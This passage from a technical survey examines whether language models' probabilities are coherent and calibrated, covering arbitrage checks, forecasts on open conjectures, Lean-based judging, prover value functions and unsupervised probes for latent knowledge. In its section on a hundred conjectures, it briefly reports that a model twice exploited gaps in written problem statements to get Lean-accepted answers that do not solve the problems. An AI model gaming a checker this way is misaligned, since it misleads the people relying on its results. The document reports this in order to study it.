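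Paleka and colleagues tested ten rules on questions about future events and counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58 percent of negation checks on prediction-market questions and 56 percent of checks that reworded the same question. It failed only 24 percent of conjunction checks, but the conjunction rule allows a range of values, so it is easier to satisfy than an equation.

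A model can pass each small check separately and still be incoherent, as with the three parity claims in an earlier section. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) therefore searched for the best set of bets on a whole group of events at once. They divided the next day's return on a stock into four ranges, which generate 14 events such as "the return falls in one of the two middle ranges". With so few basic outcomes, a computer can find the best bets quickly.

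In one case, the model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to the two middle ranges of the stock's return, but 0.8167 to the return falling in either. Buying a third of a ticket on each range and selling a third of a ticket on the combination earns (0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833)/3, or about 0.011, whatever the stock does. Any coherent set of probabilities must also differ from the model's by at least this amount on at least one event.

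Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Adding questions about two stocks together, or about several days, raised the profits. Irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" also made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, and some increased its incoherence tenfold. Random variation wasn't the main cause, since 95 percent of its answers were identical in all five repetitions.

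Asking GPT-OSS-120B for all 14 probabilities in one prompt reduced the profit almost to zero. The model can evidently make its answers consistent when it gives them together, but this doesn't help someone who asks one question at a time. A test that puts related questions in the same prompt will therefore make a model look more coherent than it is in ordinary use.

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) asked smaller models the same factual question in different formats, including a yes/no question in Russian and a true/false question in English. Buying a claim in the format where the model gave it a lower probability and selling it where the model gave it a higher one earned an average of 0.15 per unit staked from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.064 from one with 7 billion. The larger model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but on questions about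 which of two mountains is higher or which of two rivers is longer, the median profit was between 0.43 and 0.48. The maximum for such a pair is 0.5, which occurs when a model is certain of both a claim and its negation, or is certain in one format that a claim is true and in the other that it is false.

### Does disagreement reveal mistakes?

Coherence checks need no answer key, so they would be especially useful if incoherent estimates were also inaccurate. Within each of Potash's seven models, items with larger residuals tended to have larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual exceeded 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1.

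Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because if two estimates of the same quantity differ by 0.6, at least one must be off by 0.3 or more. Potash points this out but doesn't calculate how much of the correlation it explains. As a rough guide, if the errors in the direct and assembled answers were independent, normally distributed and equally large, the residual would have a rank correlation of about 0.37 with the error in the direct answer. The actual errors are unlikely to be independent, so this isn't a precise correction, but it suggests that much of the observed correlation could be arithmetic. A large residual is still a valid warning, since it proves that at least one of the two answers is wrong.

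A model can have a small residual and still give inaccurate probabilities. GPT-6.1 Sol's mean residual was 0.08, but its direct answers were off by an average of 0.34. Some of that error comes from converting words like "usually" into the hidden numbers behind an item, and a model that makes the same mistakes in this conversion every time will look coherent.

The residual also doesn't show which answer to trust. When a model's two answers clearly disagreed, the assembled one was closer to the truth 64 percent of the time for Gemini but only 28 percent for Haiku. Over all items, splitting a question into cases gave the better answer less than half the time for every model.

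Comparisons between models give similar results to comparisons within them. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, the more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but their Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216, while the guaranteed profits differed by a factor of about 100. Paleka and colleagues found correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 between overall arbitrage profit and Brier score on two sets of questions. The rule for conditional probabilities had the highest correlations, 0.92 and 0.71, while negation had 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. Better models may simply be better at both coherence and accuracy, in which case making a given model more coherent need not make it more accurate.

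Paleka and colleagues asked a forecaster related questions and replaced its answers with the consistent ones that a bettor would move them to. This made the forecaster more consistent on the rules they used for the repair, but didn't reliably make it more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

A model can also pass coherence checks by giving extreme probabilities, even if they are wrong. Dragonevskiy's 7-billion-parameter model had a median guaranteed profit near zero on checks within a single format, but it gave probabilities near 0 or 1 on almost every item. A model that answers only 0 or 1 passes many checks as long as its answers don't contradict each other. A low incoherence score is therefore more informative when the model gives many intermediate probabilities.

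### Can one predict how a model will change its mind?

All the tests so far compare answers to different questions. Another compares a model's estimates for one question before and after it reasons. By the martingale property, a well-run estimator's starting estimate shouldn't predict the direction in which it will move. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure violations with a regression,

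change in estimate = M × starting estimate + constant + error,

where the slope M should be 0. If M is 0.1, two estimates that start at 0.3 and 0.8 move a further 0.05 apart on average. Positive values mean that high estimates tend to rise relative to low ones.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, with three kinds of instructions and three kinds of question. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.086 for predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and 0.103 for disputed questions of value, so the effect can build up over several steps. When two copies of a model debated a forecast instead, none of the 18 scores differed clearly from zero.

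He and colleagues call a positive score belief entrenchment, but it could also come from starting estimates that are too cautious. Suppose a model starts at 0.6 on claims of which 80 percent are true, and at 0.4 on claims of which 20 percent are true. Good reasoning would move its estimates towards 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a positive M even though the estimates improved. The property would still fail, because the starting estimates had predictable errors, but the reasoning wouldn't be at fault. Higher scores went with less accurate forecasts, which supports their reading, though they didn't find this link for conference papers.

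The scores depend on ratings by another model, usually GPT-4o, which read each step and rated the belief it expressed. Random errors in rating the starting belief would push M down, so they can't explain the positive values. The models tested are well behind current ones, and He and colleagues left systematic tests of models trained to reason by reinforcement learning for later work.

### What this implies for mathematical claims

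The evidence about mathematics is thin. None of these studies measures the probabilities a model gives to a theorem and its negation, to two equivalent forms of a conjecture, or to a lemma and a theorem that follows from it. Most use questions about events, texts or everyday situations. Dragonevskiy's questions about capitals and rivers at least have settled answers, but a model can't work them out by reasoning.

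Potash's items that supply every number are the closest to mathematical claims, since answering them is pure calculation. On the simpler ones, no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055 in any group, though each group contained only five to ten cases. On the longer ones, which join several facts, some models were incoherent even though the exact answer could be calculated. The mean residual was 0.01 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.05 for Claude Opus 5.5, but 0.19 for DeepSeek and 0.38 for Haiku.

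One calculation shows how a coherence check can catch a mathematical slip. A table lists 300 batteries from two production lines, and the question is how many would keep their capacity if all of them had slow charging. The correct method weights the success rate on each line by that line's share of the batteries, which gives

0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605.

DeepSeek's values for these parts were all correct, but its direct answer was 0.6735. That is the raw success rate among the batteries that actually had slow charging (132 of 196), most of which came from the better line. Comparing the direct answer with the one the parts imply reveals the mistake without an answer key.

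Good results on calculations are probably weak evidence of coherence on open conjectures. A model that finishes every calculation correctly is coherent because the truth is coherent, but this stops helping when it can't finish. Jev's negation errors were concentrated where it was uncertain, and Dragonevskiy's larger model did worst on comparisons it didn't have the answer to. I expect sensitivity to wording to carry over to mathematics, since it has appeared with stock prices, labelled texts and geography, but the error rates from those subjects shouldn't be applied to mathematics.

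Mathematics makes it easier to check how claims are logically related. Paleka and colleagues used a language model to write related questions about the news and another call to check the relations, such as whether a negation really was one. With formal statements, a proof checker can verify that two claims are equivalent or that one implies the other. Researchers could test coherence directly by asking a model, in separate conversations, for the probabilities of a statement, its formal negation and a provably equivalent version, using statements that the model can't settle in the time allowed.

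## How well does a model's confidence match which claims are proved?

A model that gives a conjecture a probability of 0.7 may be estimating the chance that the conjecture is true, that it is provable in a given system, that a particular prover will find a proof within its resource limit, or that a checker will accept what the prover writes. The probabilities of a conjecture and its negation must sum to 1 only when they are probabilities of truth.

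| Event | Sum of the probabilities for A and "not A" |
|---|---|
| The claim is true | exactly 1 |
| The claim is provable in a given consistent system | at most 1 |
| This prover finds a correct proof within its budget | at most 1, often much less |
| This checker accepts the prover's output | more than 1 is possible if the checker makes mistakes |

### Finding a proof and being true

Suppose a prover has a day to work on A, with a 0.3 chance of proving it and a 0.1 chance of proving "not A". These two numbers need not add up to 1, because the prover has a 0.6 chance of finding neither proof. Treating 0.3 as the probability that A is true would make A seem probably false, even though the prover is three times as likely to prove A as to refute it. If the prover's proofs are sound, the two numbers imply only that the probability that A is true lies between 0.3 and 0.9.

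Dividing both numbers by 0.4 gives 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to 1. But this assumes the claims the prover fails on are true as often as the ones it settles. This assumption is often wrong, since a single counterexample refutes a universal claim while a proof has to cover every case. The right update after a failed search also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who gave A a probability of 0.6 beforehand should move to (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.5 if the day ends with neither a proof nor a disproof, but someone who started at 0.75 should stay there.

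The chance of finding a proof can also break the rule that a claim is at least as probable as anything that implies it. For example, the claim that the sum of the first n odd numbers is n² implies the weaker claim that the sum is a perfect square. The stronger claim is easy to prove by induction, because n² plus the next odd number, 2n + 1, is (n + 1)². Induction on the weaker claim fails, because adding an odd number to an unspecified square need not give another square. A prover with little time may therefore be more likely to prove the stronger claim.

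### A hundred conjectures chosen by the model

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's forecasts with its results on open problems in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. On August 12, 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures, half little known and half moderately well known, that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of settling in one or two sessions. The model assigned each a probability of success between 0.50 and 0.99, and by September 1 it had attempted them all.

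Success meant either a proof or a counterexample. Each forecast is therefore the chance of proving the conjecture plus the chance of refuting it, so a forecast of 0.85 doesn't show whether the model expects the conjecture to be true.

Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, three were not clear true-or-false questions, and in two the model had exploited a gap in the written statement. Of the other 87, the model solved 9, or 10.3 percent. Its forecasts averaged 0.617, which corresponds to about 54 expected solutions.

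| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. Always answering 0.103, the fraction of problems that were solved, would have scored 0.093, although nobody knew that fraction in advance. The AUROC was 0.714, so a solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71 percent of the time.

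Most of the error is a constant overestimate. Lowering every forecast by 0.513, the average gap between forecast and outcome, would reduce the Brier score by 0.513², to about 0.088. Forecasting the base rate for every problem scores 0.093, only slightly worse, so the model's ranking of problems adds little by this measure. The ranking could still help someone choose what to work on. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or more (23.5 percent), 3.3 times the rate for the other 70 (5 solved, or 7.1 percent).

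The evidence for the ranking is weaker than these figures suggest, because some of the problems are closely related. One argument settled two of the nine and another settled three, so the nine solutions amount to about six independent successes. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled whole groups of related problems, the 95 percent interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. Eight of the nine solved problems were also on the little-known list. The ninth was better known, and the model had given it the lowest forecast allowed, 0.50.

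Another difficulty is that the paper doesn't specify how many attempts or tokens each problem received. If the model used more of either on the problems it had rated highly, the forecasts partly caused the results they seem to predict. According to an appendix, this may have happened, so the comparison doesn't establish any saving in computation.

Such details can't explain overconfidence this large. Leaving out problems rated below 0.5 doesn't explain it either, because calibration has to hold at each forecast value separately. But the request for 100 problems rated at 0.5 or above may have inflated the ratings, if the model would otherwise have rated fewer than 100 that high. Since the study has no forecasts below 0.5, it can't show whether the model would give low ratings to problems it has almost no chance of solving.

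Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often treated a plausible reduction as a proof. It reduced the problem it rated at 0.90 to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove. It reduced another, rated at 0.85, to finding the signs of two explicit quantities, which it couldn't determine.

The two answers that exploited gaps show that a checker can accept an answer that doesn't solve the problem. One conjecture concerned an equation with a parameter a, and the written version allowed a = 0, where the equation imposes no condition. The model gave a counterexample with a = 0, and Lean accepted it. The Lean proofs for these two answers are complete, whereas several of the genuine solutions assume geometric facts because Mathlib doesn't yet contain the theory behind them.

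### Low calibration error at a low success rate

*TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains a much larger set of research problems. Its 398 challenges are based on theorems from 138 recent papers in theoretical computer science, and each requires a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Each model stated its confidence in its proof while writing it. Three copies of GPT-5.5 then judged the proof, which counted as accepted if at least two of them passed it.

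The calibration error in the table is similar to ECE, but it squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root of the average. "High", "xhigh" and "max" are settings for how much a model reasons.

| Model | Calibration error (points) | Proofs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 high | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 xhigh | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 max | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol xhigh | 4.3 | 15.6 |
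| GPT-5.6 Sol max | 10.8 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol high | 11.7 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.5 high | 17.3 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.5 xhigh | 19.1 | 10.8 |

Claude Opus 4.8 has the smallest errors, but small errors are nearly automatic for a model that rarely succeeds. At the "high" setting, the judges accepted 8 of its 398 proofs. A program that answered "2 percent" every time would have all its forecasts in one bin and an error of about zero, and one that always answered "0" would have an error of 2 points. Neither program could distinguish the eight accepted proofs from the rest. Yang and colleagues give the same warning and call for Brier scores and expert labels. The table is more informative about GPT-5.5, whose errors are larger than if it had always answered "0".

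These forecasts predict whether particular judges will accept a proof. One author checked ten accepted proofs by GPT-5.5 and found them all correct, but a change of judge can still matter. In a separate comparison, one way of organising GPT-5.5's work produced accepted proofs for 84 challenges over five runs. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same proofs, the number fell to 72. A forecast calibrated for the first judge would have been 3 percentage points too high for the second, a gap larger than the acceptance rate for Opus 4.8's own proofs.

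A mechanical checker avoids this problem. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, gave models problems in very simple logical languages, where a program can check every step. When models had to fill gaps in chains of equations and state their confidence, many were strongly overconfident. Models also often wrote invalid steps that they correctly rejected when shown the same inference in isolation. Writing a step in effect treats it as valid, so this is incoherence about proofs themselves.

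### Using Lean only where it is reliable

A proof that Lean accepts is nearly conclusive for the formal statement. Using Lean to judge an answer written in ordinary language is less reliable, because the translation may be unfaithful and the prover may fail on a correct answer. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters on 378 problems with short answers. A small model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a program grouped those with equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5. A second model translated the four most common answers into Lean, and a prover tried to prove each translation.

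Lean accepted a proof of at least one answer for only 28 percent of the problems. When at least three quarters of the 32 solutions gave a proved answer, the most common proved answer was correct 96 percent of the time. When fewer than a quarter did, it was correct 20 percent of the time, though this group included only about ten problems with a proof. Proofs of rare answers usually resulted from translation errors.

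Bourigault and colleagues checked 45 of the formal statements by hand and estimated that only about 43 percent of the proved statements expressed the original problem. For example, the answer to one problem was 129, but the statement proved in Lean was that some number greater than 125 equals 129. This would be true even if 129 were the wrong answer.

To fix this, they accept a proved answer only when enough of the 32 solutions agree with it and no strong rival answer remains unproved. Otherwise, they abstain. They set the thresholds using problems with known answers, requiring 95 percent confidence that at most 15 percent of accepted answers are wrong.

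The number of error-free answers needed for such a guarantee is easy to calculate. If the true error rate were 15 percent, m accepted answers would all be right with probability 0.85ᵐ. This drops below 5 percent at m = 19, so 19 accepted answers without an error are enough to certify one rule chosen in advance. Bourigault and colleagues wanted to search 125 combinations of thresholds, so they had to divide the 5 percent among them, and 0.85ᵐ drops below 0.05/125 only at m = 49. Of the 151 problems for setting the thresholds, Lean would have proved an answer to only about 42. The method abstained on every problem in all 20 random divisions of the data.

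A translator specialised in formal proof raised the share of problems with a proved answer from 28 to 79 percent. The same method then gave a guarantee in 17 of the 20 divisions, accepting about 48 percent of answers, of which 98 percent were correct. Always choosing the most common of the 32 answers, without using Lean, was right 91 percent of the time.

The guarantee applies only to the average over accepted answers, and only if later problems resemble the ones used to set the thresholds. It does not cover answers that Lean left unproved. Bourigault and colleagues treat those as unresolved, since a proof attempt may fail because of a bad translation, a gap in Mathlib or a lack of time.

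### What training for correct answers does to confidence

Companies train models to reason largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts many problems, and a program rewards it whenever its final answer is right. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this way and measured its confidence before and after on five sets of competition problems. They measured confidence both from the probabilities the model assigned to its own text and by asking it to state its confidence as a number.

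| Measure of confidence | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of its text, before | 49.0 | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Probability of its text, after | 60.4 | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated number, before | 46.4 | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated number, after | 57.4 | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues describe the result as a loss of calibration, but their table shows mixed results. After training, ECE improved whether confidence was measured by the probability of the text or by the number the model stated, partly because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already high. Overconfidence grew on the first measure and shrank on the second. (By the paper's formula, overconfidence is one part of ECE and can't exceed it, so the reported values must use a different weighting.) Both measures became worse at ranking right answers above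 wrong ones, and the stated number ended up little better than guessing.

Training raises the probability of the text because a model gets the most reward by always giving the likelier answer. Suppose it can't tell which of two answers is right, but one is right 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. If it gives the first with probability q, its expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is largest at q = 1. Training therefore pushes the probability of the text toward 1, while the answer's chance of being right stays at 0.6. The text's probability then measures how settled the model's choice is rather than how likely the answer is to be correct.

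One remedy subtracts a penalty based on the Brier score from the reward. In this experiment it reduced ECE to 0.139 but limited accuracy to 56.5 percent. Ma and colleagues prove that, for an overconfident model whose confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, the change that most improves accuracy also worsens calibration. They avoid this conflict by having the model state its confidence after its reasoning and training the two parts with separate rewards. The target for the confidence combines whether this attempt was right with the share of eight attempts that were right. This method reached 60.8 percent accuracy and an ECE of 0.128.

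A small model can therefore reason well without losing calibration, at least on questions that have short known answers. But a conjecture that the model fails on in all eight attempts would give a target of 0, so the confidence would again be an estimate of the model's own success.

### What a prover's search values predict

Many neural provers contain another kind of estimate, called a value function. A prover that builds a proof step by step has to decide which unfinished proof to continue, and the value function is a trained model that scores each one. Provers differ in what their value functions predict, and few predict anything close to whether a claim is true, so most of these scores can't be used directly as probabilities for mathematical claims.

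AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, learns to predict how long the remaining proof will be (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). It receives a reward of −1 for every tactic (a single command in a Lean proof). When a goal splits into several subgoals, only the one with the longest proof counts. If two subgoals need 5 and 9 more tactics, the value just before the split should be −10, because the splitting tactic is added to the longer subgoal's 9. *NanoProof* (2026), an open prover closely based on this design, similarly uses minus the depth of the proof tree. A false claim and a true one with a very long proof can both get low values.

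Other provers only rank their options. *Compile to Compress* (2026) trains its value function on pairs of unfinished attempts to learn which is more promising. Adding 10 to every score would leave the search unchanged, so calibration has no meaning for these scores.

A few definitions do involve probabilities. In *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, the value is the chance of reaching a verified proof within the remaining budget. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) justifies its rewards by comparing them with an ideal, the chance of eventually completing a valid proof. Because both probabilities describe a prover's success, a true claim that the prover can't prove would correctly get a value near 0, as would its negation.

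*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a stated probability of this kind to divide up a search budget. After five failed attempts at a theorem, a language model estimates the chance that a longer search will succeed, and theorems below a threshold get a shorter search. This cut search costs by 21 to 29 percent. The saving alone doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because shortening the search for any group of theorems saves money. The shorter searches also make calibration harder to test, because they lower the chance of solving the theorems with low estimates. A fair test needs the same budget for every theorem, as it would for the hundred conjectures.

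Consistency between a goal and its subgoals is a separate question. Suppose a goal follows from two subgoals, and a prover has a 0.8 chance of proving one and a 0.7 chance of proving the other, with enough budget for both. By the limits on conjunctions, it proves both with probability between 0.5 and 0.7. If the prover is certain to try this route, a value of 0.3 for the goal contradicts the values for the subgoals. One could test a value function by comparing its direct prediction for a goal with what its predictions for the subgoals imply, much as Potash compared direct and assembled answers.

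Published results for provers mostly concern how many theorems they solve and at what cost, and tests of how well their confidence matches which claims are proved are hard to find. A search can also hide inconsistency between a model's predictions for a goal and for its subgoals. *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) predicts how many dollars each open goal will cost to prove. Its program adds up the subgoal costs in each decomposition of a goal and assigns the goal the lowest total. If one decomposition has subgoals costing 3 and 8 cents and another has a single subgoal costing 9 cents, the goal costs 9 cents, ignoring the cost of finding the decompositions. Because the program computes this total from the subgoals, the numbers in the search tree agree even if the original predictions didn't.

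LEVER corrects its predictions from experience. If the first prediction for a goal was 4 cents and an attempt cost 16, and the two are weighted equally, the new estimate is their geometric mean, 8 cents. Jain and colleagues prove that exact predictions would make the totals exact. Their prover solved 96 percent of 80 hard competition problems, compared with 80 percent for a strong rival on the same budget. But they attribute the gain to shorter conversations with the model, so it isn't evidence that the predictions are accurate.

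Yang and colleagues suspect that poor calibration limited their tree search, which solved 96 challenges over five runs, while a simpler method that only split the main theorem into subgoals solved 93. They didn't test this explanation directly. The search also scored each goal by multiplying the estimated chance of finishing it by a factor that grew as more of the work was done, so the score wasn't a plain probability. For example, a goal with a 0.6 chance and half its work complete scored 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

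A search may work better with deliberately inaccurate values. When LEVER looks for short proofs, it multiplies each predicted length by 0.2 so that unexplored routes seem short enough to try. Anyone using these values to forecast a proof's length would first have to undo the scaling.

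## Can a model be trained to be coherent, and does that make it truthful?

An estimator can be trained to give better probabilities by comparing its estimates either with known answers or with each other. The second method needs no answers, so it also works on open conjectures, but many useless estimators give perfectly consistent estimates.

### Training with answers and without them

A scoring rule is proper if an estimator gets its best average score by reporting the true frequency. The Brier score is proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −ln p for a true claim and −ln(1 − p) for a false one. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Assigning 0.99 to a false claim gives a penalty of 4.6, nearly seven times the penalty for assigning it 0.5. Under the Brier score, the penalty is about four times as large.

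Training on either score rewards both accuracy and calibration, but only on claims like those in the training set, and it doesn't guarantee coherence. Suppose 70 percent of the positively worded claims in a training set are true, and 60 percent of the negatively worded ones. A model that can use only the wording gets its best score by answering 0.7 and 0.6, so its probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1.3. Adding the negation of every claim to the set would fix this. If the original set had equal numbers of each kind, the best answers would become 0.55 and 0.45.

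A consistency penalty enforces the rule directly, without answers:

penalty = (P(A) + P(not A) − 1)².

The penalty is zero for an estimator that gives probability 1 to every true claim and 0 to every false one. It is also zero for an estimator that always gives 0.5, and for one that gives 0 to every true claim and 1 to every false one.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) added a second term to rule out the answer of 0.5. This term is the square of the smaller of the two probabilities, so it is zero only if at least one of them is zero.

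| P(A), P(not A), where A is true | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 (true and false swapped) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Their method, contrast-consistent search, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small probe on its activations, the numbers the network computes internally:

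1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both versions and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply read the last word.
4. Train the probe, a weighted sum squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, to minimise the total loss.

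Across ten sets of questions and five models, the probe averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7 percent. When wrongly answered examples preceded the questions, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

The loss is the same if true and false are swapped, so Burns and colleagues used an answer key to find which labelling was more accurate, and reported that accuracy. They note that conjunctions could in principle identify the correct labelling. If A is true and B is false, "A and B" is false. Swapping the labels makes A false but "A and B" true, which is incoherent because a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts.

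The confidence term also makes this a poor way to train probabilities for open claims, because it rewards certainty even where nobody can know the answer. An estimator that gives 0.1 to "this distant digit of pi is a 7" and 0.9 to the negation has a loss of 0.01, which it could reduce to zero by becoming certain of either one, so the loss isn't a proper score.

### Other features obey the same rules

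Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes/no property of a question can satisfy these constraints, whereas Burns and colleagues had expected few features of a language model other than truth to do so. For example, a probe has zero loss if it outputs 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version of every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse for every question with an odd number. The feature a probe learns therefore depends on which features are easiest to find in the activations.

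In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50 percent, and many of them predicted the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. In a third, they described Alice as always answering wrongly about companies. Almost half of the probes matched her answers about companies while staying accurate about everything else. They caution that the probes in the second experiment may have tracked only whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than Alice's opinion.

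The consistency term may not explain the original success. Burns and colleagues also tried a method that ignores consistency and uses the direction in which the two versions' activations differ most. It was right 70.1 percent of the time. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly describes how subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

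Farquhar and colleagues expect methods with more consistency rules to have the same weakness, because a language model probably represents what many different people believe, and those beliefs are roughly consistent too. For example, a feature that tracked Euler's beliefs would give a high probability to his 1769 conjecture about fourth powers and a low one to its negation. It would pass any check on negations, but Elkies's counterexample, which anyone can verify by arithmetic, shows that it is wrong. Settled facts can therefore eliminate some false solutions, but not those that are wrong only about open claims.

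### When some answers are known

Consistency is more useful when combined with facts. If a model learns from a checked proof that A is true, a penalty for violating implications raises its estimate for every claim it has identified as a consequence of A, though a mistake can spread in the same way.

Suppose an estimator gives P(A) = 0.9 and P(B) = 0.2, and someone then proves that A implies B. B must now be at least as probable as A. The smallest correction, measured by squared distance, moves both estimates to 0.55.

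| A | B | Total squared error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.65 | 0.405 |
| false | true | 1.45 | 0.505 |
| false | false | 0.85 | 0.605 |

The total error falls in every possible case. This holds for any set of claims, because the true answers are coherent, and moving to the nearest coherent set of probabilities can't take the estimates further from the true answers overall. But individual estimates can get worse. If both claims are true, the good estimate for A drops from 0.9 to 0.55, and if both are false, the good estimate for B rises from 0.2 to 0.55. This may partly explain why Paleka and colleagues found that repairing forecasts didn't reliably make them more accurate.

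Training with a penalty doesn't offer even this guarantee. Changing a network's weights to fix one pair of estimates changes its other estimates too, and the easiest way to reduce the penalty may be to move every estimate towards 0.5.

### Answers that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for a set of answers that support each other. It uses a language model to score how predictable each answer is given all the others,

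score = sum over n of log₂ P(answer n, given all the other answers),

and changes answers step by step to raise the score. The model can then train on the result. According to Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, this works as well as training on correct labels, but calculating the score is expensive, which restricts the method to questions with a few possible answers.

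Qiu and colleagues study a similar score that conditions each answer only on the earlier ones, so the sum is the log probability of the whole set of answers. They call this score coherence, but it does not measure agreement with the probability axioms, because it applies to a set of definite answers rather than a set of probabilities.

In their example, a model predicts which sauces someone uses. Mustard is the most likely answer for burgers and ketchup is the most likely for fries, each with probability 0.35, but the probability of both together is only 0.175. Mayonnaise on both has probability 0.3, so that pair is more coherent. The method finds coherent sets of answers to many questions by repeatedly picking a question at random and drawing a new answer to it, given the current answers to all the others.

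The theory assumes that the order of questions doesn't matter, so that P(a) × P(b given a) = P(b) × P(a given b). Bayesian reasoners satisfy this exactly, but language models do so only approximately, and Qiu and colleagues have no bound on the error.

Their first theorem limits how much worse a set of answers can do on all the questions than on a random sample of N questions with known answers. With probability 1 − δ, the two accuracies differ by at most

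√((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N),

where χ is the coherence score. For a set of answers with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a thousand known answers and δ = 0.05, the limit is 32 percentage points. With ten thousand known answers, it is 10 points. Predictable sets of answers get a tighter limit because there are fewer of them, which makes it less likely that one fits the known answers by luck.

A second theorem supports using a pretrained language model to calculate the score. The closer the model's probabilities are to those of the process that generates correct answers, the higher the guaranteed worst-case accuracy. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a higher guarantee doesn't make the method better in practice, and they haven't compared it with rival methods. They have only a conjecture for why maximising coherence alone, with no known answers, should work.

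They also consider the objection that the method could settle on a coherent conspiracy theory, and reply that pretraining has already made most such theories improbable. If so, the truth comes from the model's training data, and coherence only helps to elicit it. If the literature on an open conjecture favors the wrong answer, the same process could strengthen the error.

In the first of the two mathematics experiments, a model with one billion parameters answered 100 school-level word problems at a time, with its own earlier answers as examples in the prompt. Its weights did not change. After 40 rounds, its average accuracy had risen from 24.9 to 35.6 percent, and on separate test questions it rose from about 30 to 40 percent. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9 percent, but identifying that round requires an answer key. Meta reports 44.4 percent for the same model with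 different prompts, so the gain may come from ability that the original prompts did not elicit. In early runs, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow, self-reinforcing pattern. Generating half of the new answers with the original prompt made this less common.

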